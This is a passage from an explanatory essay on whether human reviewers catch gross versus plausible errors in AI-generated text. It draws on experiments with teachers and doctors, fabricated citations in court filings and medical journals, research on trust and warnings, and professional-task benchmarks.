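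Training also seemed to protect the 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, though the researchers caution that the sample was small. Experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues suggest the opposite. In one, described by Digital Health Insights, an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment that did nothing. Patients healed at the same rate with or without it. The doctors could see these outcomes but missed the error, much like the lay people in an earlier study.

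These results may differ because experience helps when it supplies the answer. A senior radiologist can rate an image on sight and notice that the suggested rating is different. Medical training doesn't teach doctors how well an unfamiliar treatment works, so the doctors in Viñas's experiment had to work it out from a series of outcomes, as anyone else would. This fits the Moses experiments, in which knowledge helped readers most when it came to mind at the right moment. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none of them tested this explanation.

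### Teachers checking a mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested reviewers on an error that was much easier to see. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, beside a list stating whether each of the five answers was correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the 5 was too harsh and the fair mark was 8. For the others, only one was correct, so the 5 was too lenient and the fair mark was 2. They chose at random whether to tell each teacher that a colleague or an AI had given the 5, then asked the teacher for their own mark.

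The main result is the average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

| | Mark said to be a colleague's | Mark said to be an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. So the teachers, who had a list of the correct and incorrect answers, removed on average about half of the harsh error and less than 40% of the lenient one. The averages don't show how many teachers caught the error. Half might have fully corrected the mark and the rest left it alone, or all of them might have partly corrected it.

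After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the mark was too harsh, but made no reliable difference when it was too lenient. The effect on harsh marks was modest, and most of the error that remained under the AI label also remained when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark. In this study, the main difficulty seems to be checking an answer that has already been given, whether by a person or a machine.

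Goulas and colleagues call the marks "obviously incorrect" in their summary and "plausibly incorrect" in their introduction. Seeing the mistake only requires counting four correct answers out of five, so it is close to a gross error. But some teachers may have seen the mistake and chosen not to correct it fully. When invited to comment, teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when marking. A 2 out of 10 is also discouraging for a student, which could be why teachers corrected less of the lenient error. The difference between the labels remained when the researchers moved the fair mark a point in either direction.

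The researchers attribute most of the label effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This explanation is less convincing, because teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both situations, and the researchers measured these opinions only after the teachers had given their marks. The effect was largest among teachers who were younger, held a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the researchers advise caution because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

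Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. That follows if the teachers didn't notice the mistake. If they noticed it but deferred to the grader, the experiment shows a reluctance to overrule, which may or may not be as strong for subtle errors. The researchers say that their checklist was meant to isolate this reluctance, and that real marking involves more uncertainty, time pressure and fatigue.

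### No direct comparison of gross and plausible errors

None of these trials compared how many reviewers of the same kind caught an absurd AI error and how many caught a subtle one. Goulas and colleagues leave testing larger and smaller marking errors to future experiments. The idea that reviewers catch the gross errors in AI output and miss the plausible ones therefore rests mainly on research on trick questions, proofreading and spreadsheets.

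Comparing one trial with another does not fill the gap, because the participants were different people doing different jobs. Doctors corrected a third of the faulty messages, and teachers removed about half of an error that required only counting, but the teachers' figure measures a distance, not a number of errors. In Biro's trial, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, even though the errors were very different. This might mean that visibility mattered less than expected, but with so few doctors, a large real difference in how often doctors miss each error could easily fail to show.

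*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites earlier research which found that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. This finding is the nearest thing to direct evidence. It suggests that reviewers should miss an error more often when exposing it takes a search or a calculation than when it is visible on the page, though how much more often is still unknown.

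### Invented authorities in a court filing

On 18 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The firm had learned of the errors from the opposing lawyers, Boies Schiller Flexner. According to Legal Cheek, Boies Schiller told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

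An invented case is a plausible error because its citation, with a name, volume, page, court and year, can look just like the real ones around it. Unlike many plausible errors, it is easy to expose, because a lawyer who searches for the case will not find it. Sullivan & Cromwell's office manual required lawyers to check every citation independently, and before they could use AI they had to complete two training modules that taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm admitted that the people preparing the motion had not followed its AI policy. A separate review of the citations then failed to find the errors.

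That review also missed ordinary human mistakes. The firm's list of corrections covers 21 paragraphs of the motion and another 21 in five related filings. Many of the corrections fix page numbers, dates and cross-references. The firm believes that AI caused none of the errors in the related filings, and it attributes some of those in the motion wholly or partly to manual error. As with the teachers, reviewers would probably have missed many of the same errors if no one had used AI.

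Opposing lawyers have an unusually strong reason to check citations that a tired colleague would take on trust, because every mistake they find helps their client. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, an Arizona employment case in which the other side again identified fabricated citations, this time in the plaintiff's original complaint and two later filings. Discharge letters and most business reports have no opposing side to check them.

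Court cases like these have become common. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that the legal analyst Damien Charlotin had catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content, with about five new ones appearing a day, up from two or three a month before he began. The catalogue can't show the share of errors that reviewers catch, because it leaves out filings in which a lawyer removed the invented case before anyone outside the firm saw it, and filings in which nobody ever noticed it. The increase could reflect more use of AI, more careful checking by opposing lawyers, or both.

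The catalogue probably also gives a distorted picture of which errors get through. A search can prove that a case does not exist, and a judge can then write a decision about it. If an AI summary makes a real judgment sound slightly more favourable than it was, the two sides may argue about what the judgment means, and the mistake may never be recorded.

### Fabricated references in medical journals

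*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors that had already passed review. Bove reports that Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's School of Nursing, began the work after an AI tool he was using to polish a paper inserted a reference that did not exist. He missed it, but the journal asked about it before publication.

The researchers examined almost 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, and the researchers kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, an article's number in the main medical database. Their software compared each reference with the record under that number and flagged those that did not match. More software and a language model then removed harmless mismatches such as shortened titles. The researchers searched for the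 remaining titles in four large databases, including Google Scholar, and classified a reference as fabricated if none of them contained it.

An automated system identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three people checked a sample of 500 results without knowing how the system had classified them. Based on their checks, the system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it called fabricated were probably not.

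The researchers did not estimate how many fabricated references their system missed, but it probably missed many because they excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A nonexistent article has no identifier of its own, so the system could catch a fabricated reference only if that reference carried another article's identifier.

Some of the fabrications may not have come from AI. Practical Neurology reports that the audit could not determine their cause, and that the researchers also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) as possible causes. But most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, according to Bove, which looks more like carelessness with an AI tool than like fraud.

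Peer reviewers and editors let all of these references through, but that does not mean they caught no others. The 2,810 affected papers would be what remained of about 28,000 if journals had stopped nine in ten, or of about 3,100 if they had stopped one in ten. A journal did stop Topaz's own paper, but nobody knows how many others were stopped. The rising share of affected papers could therefore come from more fabricated references in submissions, weaker checking, or both.

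Publishers rarely corrected the papers after publication either. At the time of the audit, they had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Editors can also miss false references in their own writing. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* includes an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

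### Absurd errors that reached print

On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article on stem cells in rat testes. One figure showed a rat with impossibly large genitals, and labels in the figures included nonsense such as "stem ells". The authors had made the images with Midjourney, an AI image generator, and disclosed this in the article, according to Gizmodo. Readers mocked the figures on social media, and the journal retracted the article three days after publishing it.

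Hardly anyone could look at the figure and think it correct. According to a Frontiers statement that Surgical Times reproduces, one reviewer raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for changes, but the authors did not respond and the journal published the article anyway. Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal* reports that another reviewer said they had assessed only the article's scientific merit, and that the decision to include the figure was up to the journal. Science Integrity Digest's *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis*, a blog post from the week of publication, had concluded that neither the editor nor the two peer reviewers appeared to have looked at the figures at all, which was a reasonable guess but at least partly wrong.

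One reviewer caught the error, but it still reached print. The other seems to have thought the figure was someone else's responsibility. This is a common risk when several people check the same document, because each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. The nurse with the 39 antibiotic tablets similarly relied on the barcode system.

Leftover chatbot phrases have reached print as well. Also in 2024, the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper on batteries whose introduction opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". A reader doesn't need to know anything about batteries to see that this sentence doesn't belong there. The reviewers may have skipped the introduction because it covered familiar ground, or the authors may have added the sentence after the review. Either way, apparently nobody who could have stopped it read the first line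 carefully.

The rat and the leftover phrase became famous because any reader could see what was wrong. Gross errors that survive review tend to become public quickly if the document has many readers. A fabricated reference can stay in the literature for years, because a reader has to look it up to discover the problem. Collections of embarrassing examples may therefore exaggerate the share of surviving errors that are gross. Gross errors may also stay hidden in documents with few readers, such as internal reports.

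### Reading, noticing and correcting

An error anyone would spot is caught only if someone reads the passage. For a reviewer to remove an error, three things have to happen. The reviewer must read the passage, notice the error and then correct it or get someone else to. The share of errors removed is therefore the product of three rates:

share removed = share read × share noticed when read × share corrected when noticed

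Suppose a doctor reads 60% of the lines in her discharge letters attentively. In those lines she notices 95% of the gross errors and 33% of the plausible ones, and she corrects everything she notices. If errors are equally likely in every line, she removes 57% of the gross errors (0.60 × 0.95) and 20% of the plausible ones (0.60 × 0.33). She can remove at most 60% of even the most absurd errors unless she reads more lines attentively.

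The trials measure these steps in different combinations. The teachers had only one short exercise to look at, with the evidence beside it, so their results mainly measure noticing and correcting. In the physician trial, some doctors never consulted the advice. In Biro's simulation, a doctor who sent a faulty draft unedited might have skimmed it, read it carefully without seeing the error, or seen the error and let it go. Recording how long doctors spent on each message would help distinguish skimming from the other two possibilities.

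The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Teaching doctors about apixaban may help them notice a wrong dose, but only if they read the line it appears in. Giving them fewer letters to sign might help them read more lines. A rule that no letter goes out while a reviewer's query is open would address the kind of failure that occurred at Frontiers.

Reviewers also choose which lines to skip. A doctor short of time will probably read the medicine list and skip the standard paragraph about parking and visiting hours. That is sensible, because mistakes about medicines usually do more harm, but it means a gross error in the standard paragraph may survive more often than a plausible one in the medicine list.

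## Do obvious mistakes make people check more carefully?

A doctor who finds "Take 5,000 tablets a day" in a draft letter will probably read the rest more slowly, and may then notice that the apixaban dose is two weeks out of date. If obvious mistakes do make reviewers more careful, improving a language model so that it stops making them could lead reviewers to check less carefully while plausible errors remain.

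This worry assumes both that a blunder makes people check more carefully and that a draft containing one is more likely to have hidden errors too. If only the first is true, blunders still keep reviewers alert but don't show which drafts most need attention.

### How people react to a blunder

In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson asked people to detect targets with the help of an automated aid. For some participants the aid missed targets that were easy to see, and for others it missed only difficult ones. People who saw it fail on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult ones. They also did worse overall, which suggests they rejected good advice along with the bad.

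Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain such reactions as projection. People assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI, so they conclude that an AI that fails at something easy must be poor in general. The researchers asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a school mathematics problem, showed them how it had done on a different problem, and asked again. Seeing it fail lowered people's expectations more when the failed problem was easy for humans.

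They found a similar reaction to Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back and advice on baby food are both useless, but the baby food answer is much stranger. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw real conversations in which Dewey's answers were equally useless but differed in strangeness. The stranger answers lowered people's expectations of the chatbot by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw the stranger answers chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

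Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected the same pattern but did not find it. In their preregistered experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. Someone who expects it to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

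Seeing more failures led people to bid less, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. But people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference small enough to be chance.

The conflict may arise partly because opinions change more readily than behaviour. Failures on simple diagrams lowered the participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than other failures did, but they did not lower the participants' bids more.

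Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid clearly less than those who saw five on complex ones. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If the result holds up, people who follow AI may already expect it to fail at easy things, and obvious mistakes may alarm people less as more of them get used to seeing them.

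Anthis and colleagues suggest a further explanation, that their tool was odd but predictable. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so they could easily learn that the tool failed on the simple ones. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice on baby food can't tell when the next such answer will come. The researchers propose a follow-up in which the pattern of errors is hard to see, and they expect this to put people off more than failures on easy tasks do. A badly drawn three-box diagram is also less absurd than the baby food answer, which may matter too.

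### Distrust and checking

These experiments are better evidence about trust and use than about checking. Participants in the diagram experiment could decline to use the tool, but they could not inspect its work and correct it. A doctor given a draft letter will usually use it in some form, so the question is whether she reads the next line more carefully after finding an obvious mistake.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey came closer to measuring this. Their participants supervised a technical system with an aid that identified faults, and the researchers looked at complacency, meaning failure to check what the aid reported. Experiencing a failure of the aid affected both trust and complacency more than experiencing a correct report. That supports the first claim for failures in general, but the groups differed in when and how often the aid failed, not in how absurd the failure was.

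None of these experiments directly tested whether obvious mistakes make people check more carefully. Such a test would put a gross error near the start of some drafts and a plausible error near the end of all of them, then compare how many reviewers catch the plausible error with and without the gross one.

Such a test would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer can miss errors for two different reasons. She may be unable to tell right from wrong, or she may have become less willing to object. Psychologists call the first a matter of sensitivity and the second a matter of criterion, meaning how much evidence she needs before she marks something as wrong. The statistic d′ measures sensitivity:

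d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 16% becomes about −1. The table gives invented figures for doctors checking apixaban doses.

| Doctor | Wrong doses marked | Correct doses marked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the dosing rule and objects readily | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Knows the rule but has become reluctant to object | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |
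| Does not know the rule well | 50% | 31% | 0.5 |

The last two doctors catch the same share of wrong doses but need different help. The reluctant one has the knowledge and needs a reason to use it. The third needs the dosing rule or the drug chart, because being more suspicious would also lead that doctor to flag more correct doses.

An obvious mistake might make a doctor check the chart, which would raise her sensitivity, or it might only make her more willing to object. In either case, it can't teach her the dosing rule. The results of Madhavan and her colleagues seem closer to a greater willingness to object, since their participants became more distrustful and less accurate.

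### Errors that give no warning

An obvious mistake also gives readers feedback, because they see at once that the system was wrong. They get no such feedback from a plausible error that nobody notices. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters.

In their first two experiments, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student. The researchers then looked at how often students switched to its answer:

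| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the right answer each time | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the model's influence. The fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, which partly explains the high numbers. A third experiment instead used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who had received feedback, a model with a perfect record persuaded 67% to abandon the right answer, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a reliable difference.

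In the study by Jones and colleagues, students' trust in the model started high and fell only when they saw evidence against it. This is the best support, though indirect, for the worry that people will check less carefully once obvious mistakes disappear. If people trust a system until they discover its errors, they will keep trusting one whose remaining errors all go unnoticed, regardless of its accuracy. However, the study did not test obvious mistakes, and its model was instructed to persuade, unlike a model writing an ordinary draft.

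Students who had talked to the consistently wrong model without feedback rated it as incorrect more often than students with the accurate model rated theirs, but they followed it just as much.

### Do warnings work instead?

If blunders keep people careful, a written warning might do the same job without the blunder. Recent experiments disagree about this.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to play the part of doctors and classify tissue samples for an invented disease by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A supposed AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. Its ten wrong answers were all on the same kind of sample, in which one colour had a fairly narrow majority.

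In the first experiment, students misclassified 13% of these ten samples if they had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct (the same information), and 29% if they had no information. Only the gap between 13% and 29% was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the work with the AI. The groups did about equally well on the other samples, so the warning apparently didn't make people reject good advice. In the second experiment, a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%.

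In the third experiment, the same general warning had almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the misleading samples and unwarned ones 35%. A third group, who worked without the AI, got only 4% of them wrong, so nearly anyone who looked at the cells could see the right answer. That makes these errors close to gross. Having the evidence in view did not ensure that participants caught them, just as it did not for the Greek teachers who had a list of correct answers beside them.

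Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, got a worse result. Across four experiments, 131 people either sorted abstract shapes by a rule they had to work out or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They worked alone at first and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but could make errors. They also told half of the people to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

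Overall, the advice improved the cautious group's d′ by 0.85 and the other group's by 0.89. When the advice was right, the cautious group gained 1.4 and the other group gained 1.5. When it was wrong, it harmed both groups by about the same amount. The instruction therefore slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and gave no clear protection against bad advice. The effects were small, and in one of the four experiments the cautious group did better.

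Partway through, the researchers lowered the accuracy of the advice from about 90% to 75%, 60% and then 45%, before restoring it. Participants reported less trust and more distrust, and neither recovered when the advice improved. But they performed the same after the bad spell as before it, which suggests that even a long run of errors can lower people's stated trust in a system without much changing how they use it.

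The two sets of results may differ because a second look was more useful in the tissue task. Participants who had doubts could look at the cells again and get the answer. In the sorting tasks, many people did not know the answer, so doubt gave them no better way to choose. If this explanation is right, a warning should help a doctor catch a mix-up between "moderate" and "severe" when the scan report is open beside the draft, but do little when it is not. However, a warning can fail even when the answer is easy to check, as it did in the third tissue experiment.

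Timing could also matter, since these warnings came only once, before the work began. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout reduced overreliance. In a third study, a disclaimer given only at the start did not change people's attitudes to the output.

### Does one error mean there are more?

The second claim is about the drafts themselves, and people tend to believe it or something like it. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

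Dreyfuss and Raux give a reason to doubt this. On their 414 mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% correct and people got 67%, but its success did not correlate with how hard people found each problem. So failing an easy problem was no worse a sign than failing a hard one. Dewey, too, gave mostly useful answers despite its strange ones. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and current systems may differ.

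The AI's presentation also affected how well people learned its strengths. In another experiment, participants spent 60 rounds assigning problems to a human or an AI. The AI was better only at the problems that people find hard, so the best choice was to use it for those alone. By the end, 55% of participants did this when the AI had a name and a human manner, compared with 73% when it appeared as a neutral "black box".

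These experiments did not count both kinds of error in the same drafts, so they don't show whether plausible errors are more common in drafts that contain a gross one. If AI errors don't cluster, as Schneier and Sanders think, a gross error in one line is probably weak evidence of an error in the next. But some causes could produce both kinds. If the patient's record mixes up old and new entries, the model may get the year absurdly wrong in one place and the dose plausibly wrong in another.

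Even a real link between gross and plausible errors would be of limited use once gross errors are rare. Suppose that 20 of 200 draft letters contain a gross error, and that 8 of those 20 also contain a plausible one. Of the other 180 letters, 36 contain a plausible error. Letters with a gross error are then twice as likely to contain a plausible one (40% compared with 20%), so the doctor is right to take extra care with them. But 36 of the 44 letters with plausible errors, or 82%, contain no gross error that would prompt her to take that care.

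A gross error is a stronger warning in a finished document than in a raw draft, because it is also evidence about the review. A leftover chatbot phrase in a draft shows only that the model added some chat to its answer. In a published paper, the same phrase suggests that nobody read that passage carefully, which gives readers reason to doubt that anyone checked the references. The warning comes too late for the reviewer, but it is useful to later readers.

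### When errors become rare

Blunders might also keep reviewers alert by making errors common. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rarely there, which is called the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

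Professionals are also prone to the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher estimates that rarity might explain about half of the cancers that breast screening misses. The article adds that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling themselves that the task is important doesn't help much.

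*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis, concludes that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report them (a change in criterion), with no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity). *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes the prevailing theory that people detect only the most striking or typical targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of text, a reviewer who seldom sees an error would still catch the gross ones but miss more of the plausible ones.

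Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the trials contained a target, and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. A reviewer whose mind has wandered is hardly reading, so she could miss a gross error too.

The effect is less certain to apply to people who review AI drafts, because it depends on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a T among Ls, with a T present in 80% or 20% of displays. When participants learned after each display whether they had been right, they missed more targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, rarity made no reliable difference to misses but increased false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets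 and start to see them where there are none. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, likewise found that rarity made people more cautious about reporting a lesion only when they received feedback.

Real reviewers seldom get such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake identity documents, points out that no human screener would be needed if someone already knew the right answer in each case. Cox's results suggest that without feedback, a doctor checking hundreds of nearly perfect letters might start to query correct lines. But if she signs 300 letters and nobody complains, she may take the silence as feedback that all 300 were right, and become less willing to object to the next one. The search experiments did not include this kind of misleading reassurance, which is probably common in offices and hospitals.

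Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 letters contain 60 gross errors and 20 plausible ones, and that doctors catch 95% of the gross errors and 40% of the plausible ones. Three gross errors and 12 plausible ones get through, 15 in all. A better model then makes the same 20 plausible errors and no gross ones. If the doctors check less carefully and catch only 25% of the plausible errors, 15 errors still get through, all of them plausible. If they catch 35%, 13 get through, which is fewer in total but one more plausible error than before.

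## Which kind of error is more common in current AI systems?

The last example assumed a better model that stops making gross errors but keeps making plausible ones. This may be true of real systems, but it is hard to tell because people report gross errors when they see them and find plausible ones only through an audit. A doctor who reads "Take 5,000 tablets a day" will report it, but an out-of-date apixaban dose will be counted only if someone compares the letter with the drug chart.

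Suppose a batch of letters contains 50 gross errors and 50 plausible ones, and the hospital logs the errors its doctors notice. If they catch 90% of the gross errors and 20% of the plausible ones, the log will list 45 gross errors and 10 plausible ones. Anyone reading it will conclude that 82% of the model's errors are gross, when only half are. Dividing each count by its catch rate would correct the log (45 ÷ 0.9 and 10 ÷ 0.2 both give 50), but reliable estimates of the catch rate for plausible errors are scarce. If the hospital assumed 40% instead of 20%, it would estimate 25 plausible errors, half the true number.

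Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, avoid this problem because the tester already has the answers. But most benchmarks record only whether an answer was right. On a question about the apixaban dose in the third week, the plausible error "10 mg" and the gross error "5,000 tablets" would both score zero.

The tests contain errors too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples of questions from 15 popular benchmarks that most people considered solved. Models scored around 95% on some of them. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions explained more than half of the apparent failures, but the rest were real mistakes by the models, contrary to the usual view that faulty questions explained them all. The researchers inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, but they would have missed any question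 on which all the models agreed with a wrong answer key, so their count of faulty questions is a minimum.

Studies that describe failures in more detail usually sort them by cause or severity, so it takes some interpretation to say which were gross.

### Professional documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which models carry out professional assignments from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the assignments, which call for finished products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's version with a professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

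The researchers took the work on which GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had lost to the professional, and asked further experts how bad it was:

| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic if used (harmful or dangerously wrong) | About 3% |
| Bad (unfit for use, but not dangerous) | About 26% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | About 48% |
| Better than the professional's after all | About 23% |

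The researchers put the top two rows at roughly 29% together, and the figures for "bad" and "acceptable" follow by subtraction.

This scale measures severity, but its examples also indicate how visible the errors are. The examples of bad work are gross errors: rambling nonsense, irrelevant answers and incoherent ones. Catastrophic work could be gross, such as an insult to a customer, or plausible, such as a wrong diagnosis. The acceptable work may contain no error, since a report can lose simply because it has less helpful detail. If the examples are typical, most of the GPT-5 work that was unfit for use failed in ways a competent reader would notice.

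The experts also cited many visible faults in the AI versions as reasons for preferring the professional's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 often promised a file and did not deliver it, ignored the data supplied or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but experts gave these errors as the reason less often. That may understate how common such errors were, because an expert who has already seen black squares scattered over a page has enough reason to prefer the other version and may never find a wrong total.

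GPT-5 put black squares in more than half of its PDFs and made egregious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files. It was then given added instructions to turn each page into an image, look at it and fix whatever was wrong. The model inspected its work this way in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%.

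So a written instruction removed one very common gross error but left many others. The same instruction would do little to fix a spreadsheet that uses last year's tax rate, because the page would look right. This is some reason to expect developers to eliminate gross errors faster than plausible ones.

Models have improved a good deal since then. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports a win rate of 70.9% against professionals by December 2025, while the best model in the original study won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads and Kimi K3.1 Pro is close behind. These overall scores show that models do better work, but not what kinds of failures remain.

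### Freelance projects

Longer projects produced much cruder failures. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, models that can use software and carry out many steps on their own, on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project. Human evaluators compared each result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

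The researchers then sorted the faults that evaluators described. A single piece of work could have several.

| Fault | Share of AI work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | A file that is empty or in an unusable format |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds when the client asked for 8 minutes |
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings built from basic shapes |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

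A client would notice nearly all of these without special knowledge. Other faults were subtler, such as floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, which a reader can find only by comparing the two.

The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge work that had taken a professional more than a day, which is consistent with most of the faults being easy to see. Their 94.4% rate of agreement with each other is very little further evidence of this, because almost all the projects failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

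Crude failures also hide subtle ones. Evaluators can't check the measurements in a file that won't open, and they don't need to check the spelling of captions in a video that is only eight seconds long. The low number of plausible errors in this study therefore doesn't mean that the agents made few of them.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's 2026 update to the test, reports much better results. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects to a professional standard, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The update does not repeat the table of faults, but its examples suggest the faults have become harder to see. Fable 5's engagement ring looks far better than earlier attempts, and the crude prongs holding the stone are noticeable only on a closer look.

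Another project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture but made it with an image generator. The 3D model itself was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client would see this gross error immediately on opening the model, but not from the picture alone.

The update also contains a more systematic clue that newer models' failures may be less obvious. The researchers set an AI judge's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of earlier models' work, as people had. The same judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. If the newer models' failures had been as obvious as the older ones', the old threshold should have worked roughly as well. The Center for AI Safety attributes the gap to the judge's weak computer skills, because it could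 not reliably open a 3D project and inspect the shapes. That explanation is compatible with a shift towards less visible faults, because the inability to inspect a project matters more when the project looks good on the surface.

Part of this shift may come from the separate AI critic that checked the newer agents' work. It opened each piece of work, took screenshots and sent it back for revision until the work passed or the money ran out. This process removes faults the critic can detect, so the ones it misses make up a larger share of those that remain.

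### Office agents

The most recent detailed counts are from *CoworkerBench* (November 2026), in which Barres, Mekala and colleagues gave AI agents a simulated day at work. Each agent had a job in a small organisation, with email, chat, a calendar and files, and other language models played its colleagues. The 100 tasks covered 60 occupations and included 566 checks, each for one thing the agent had to do or avoid.

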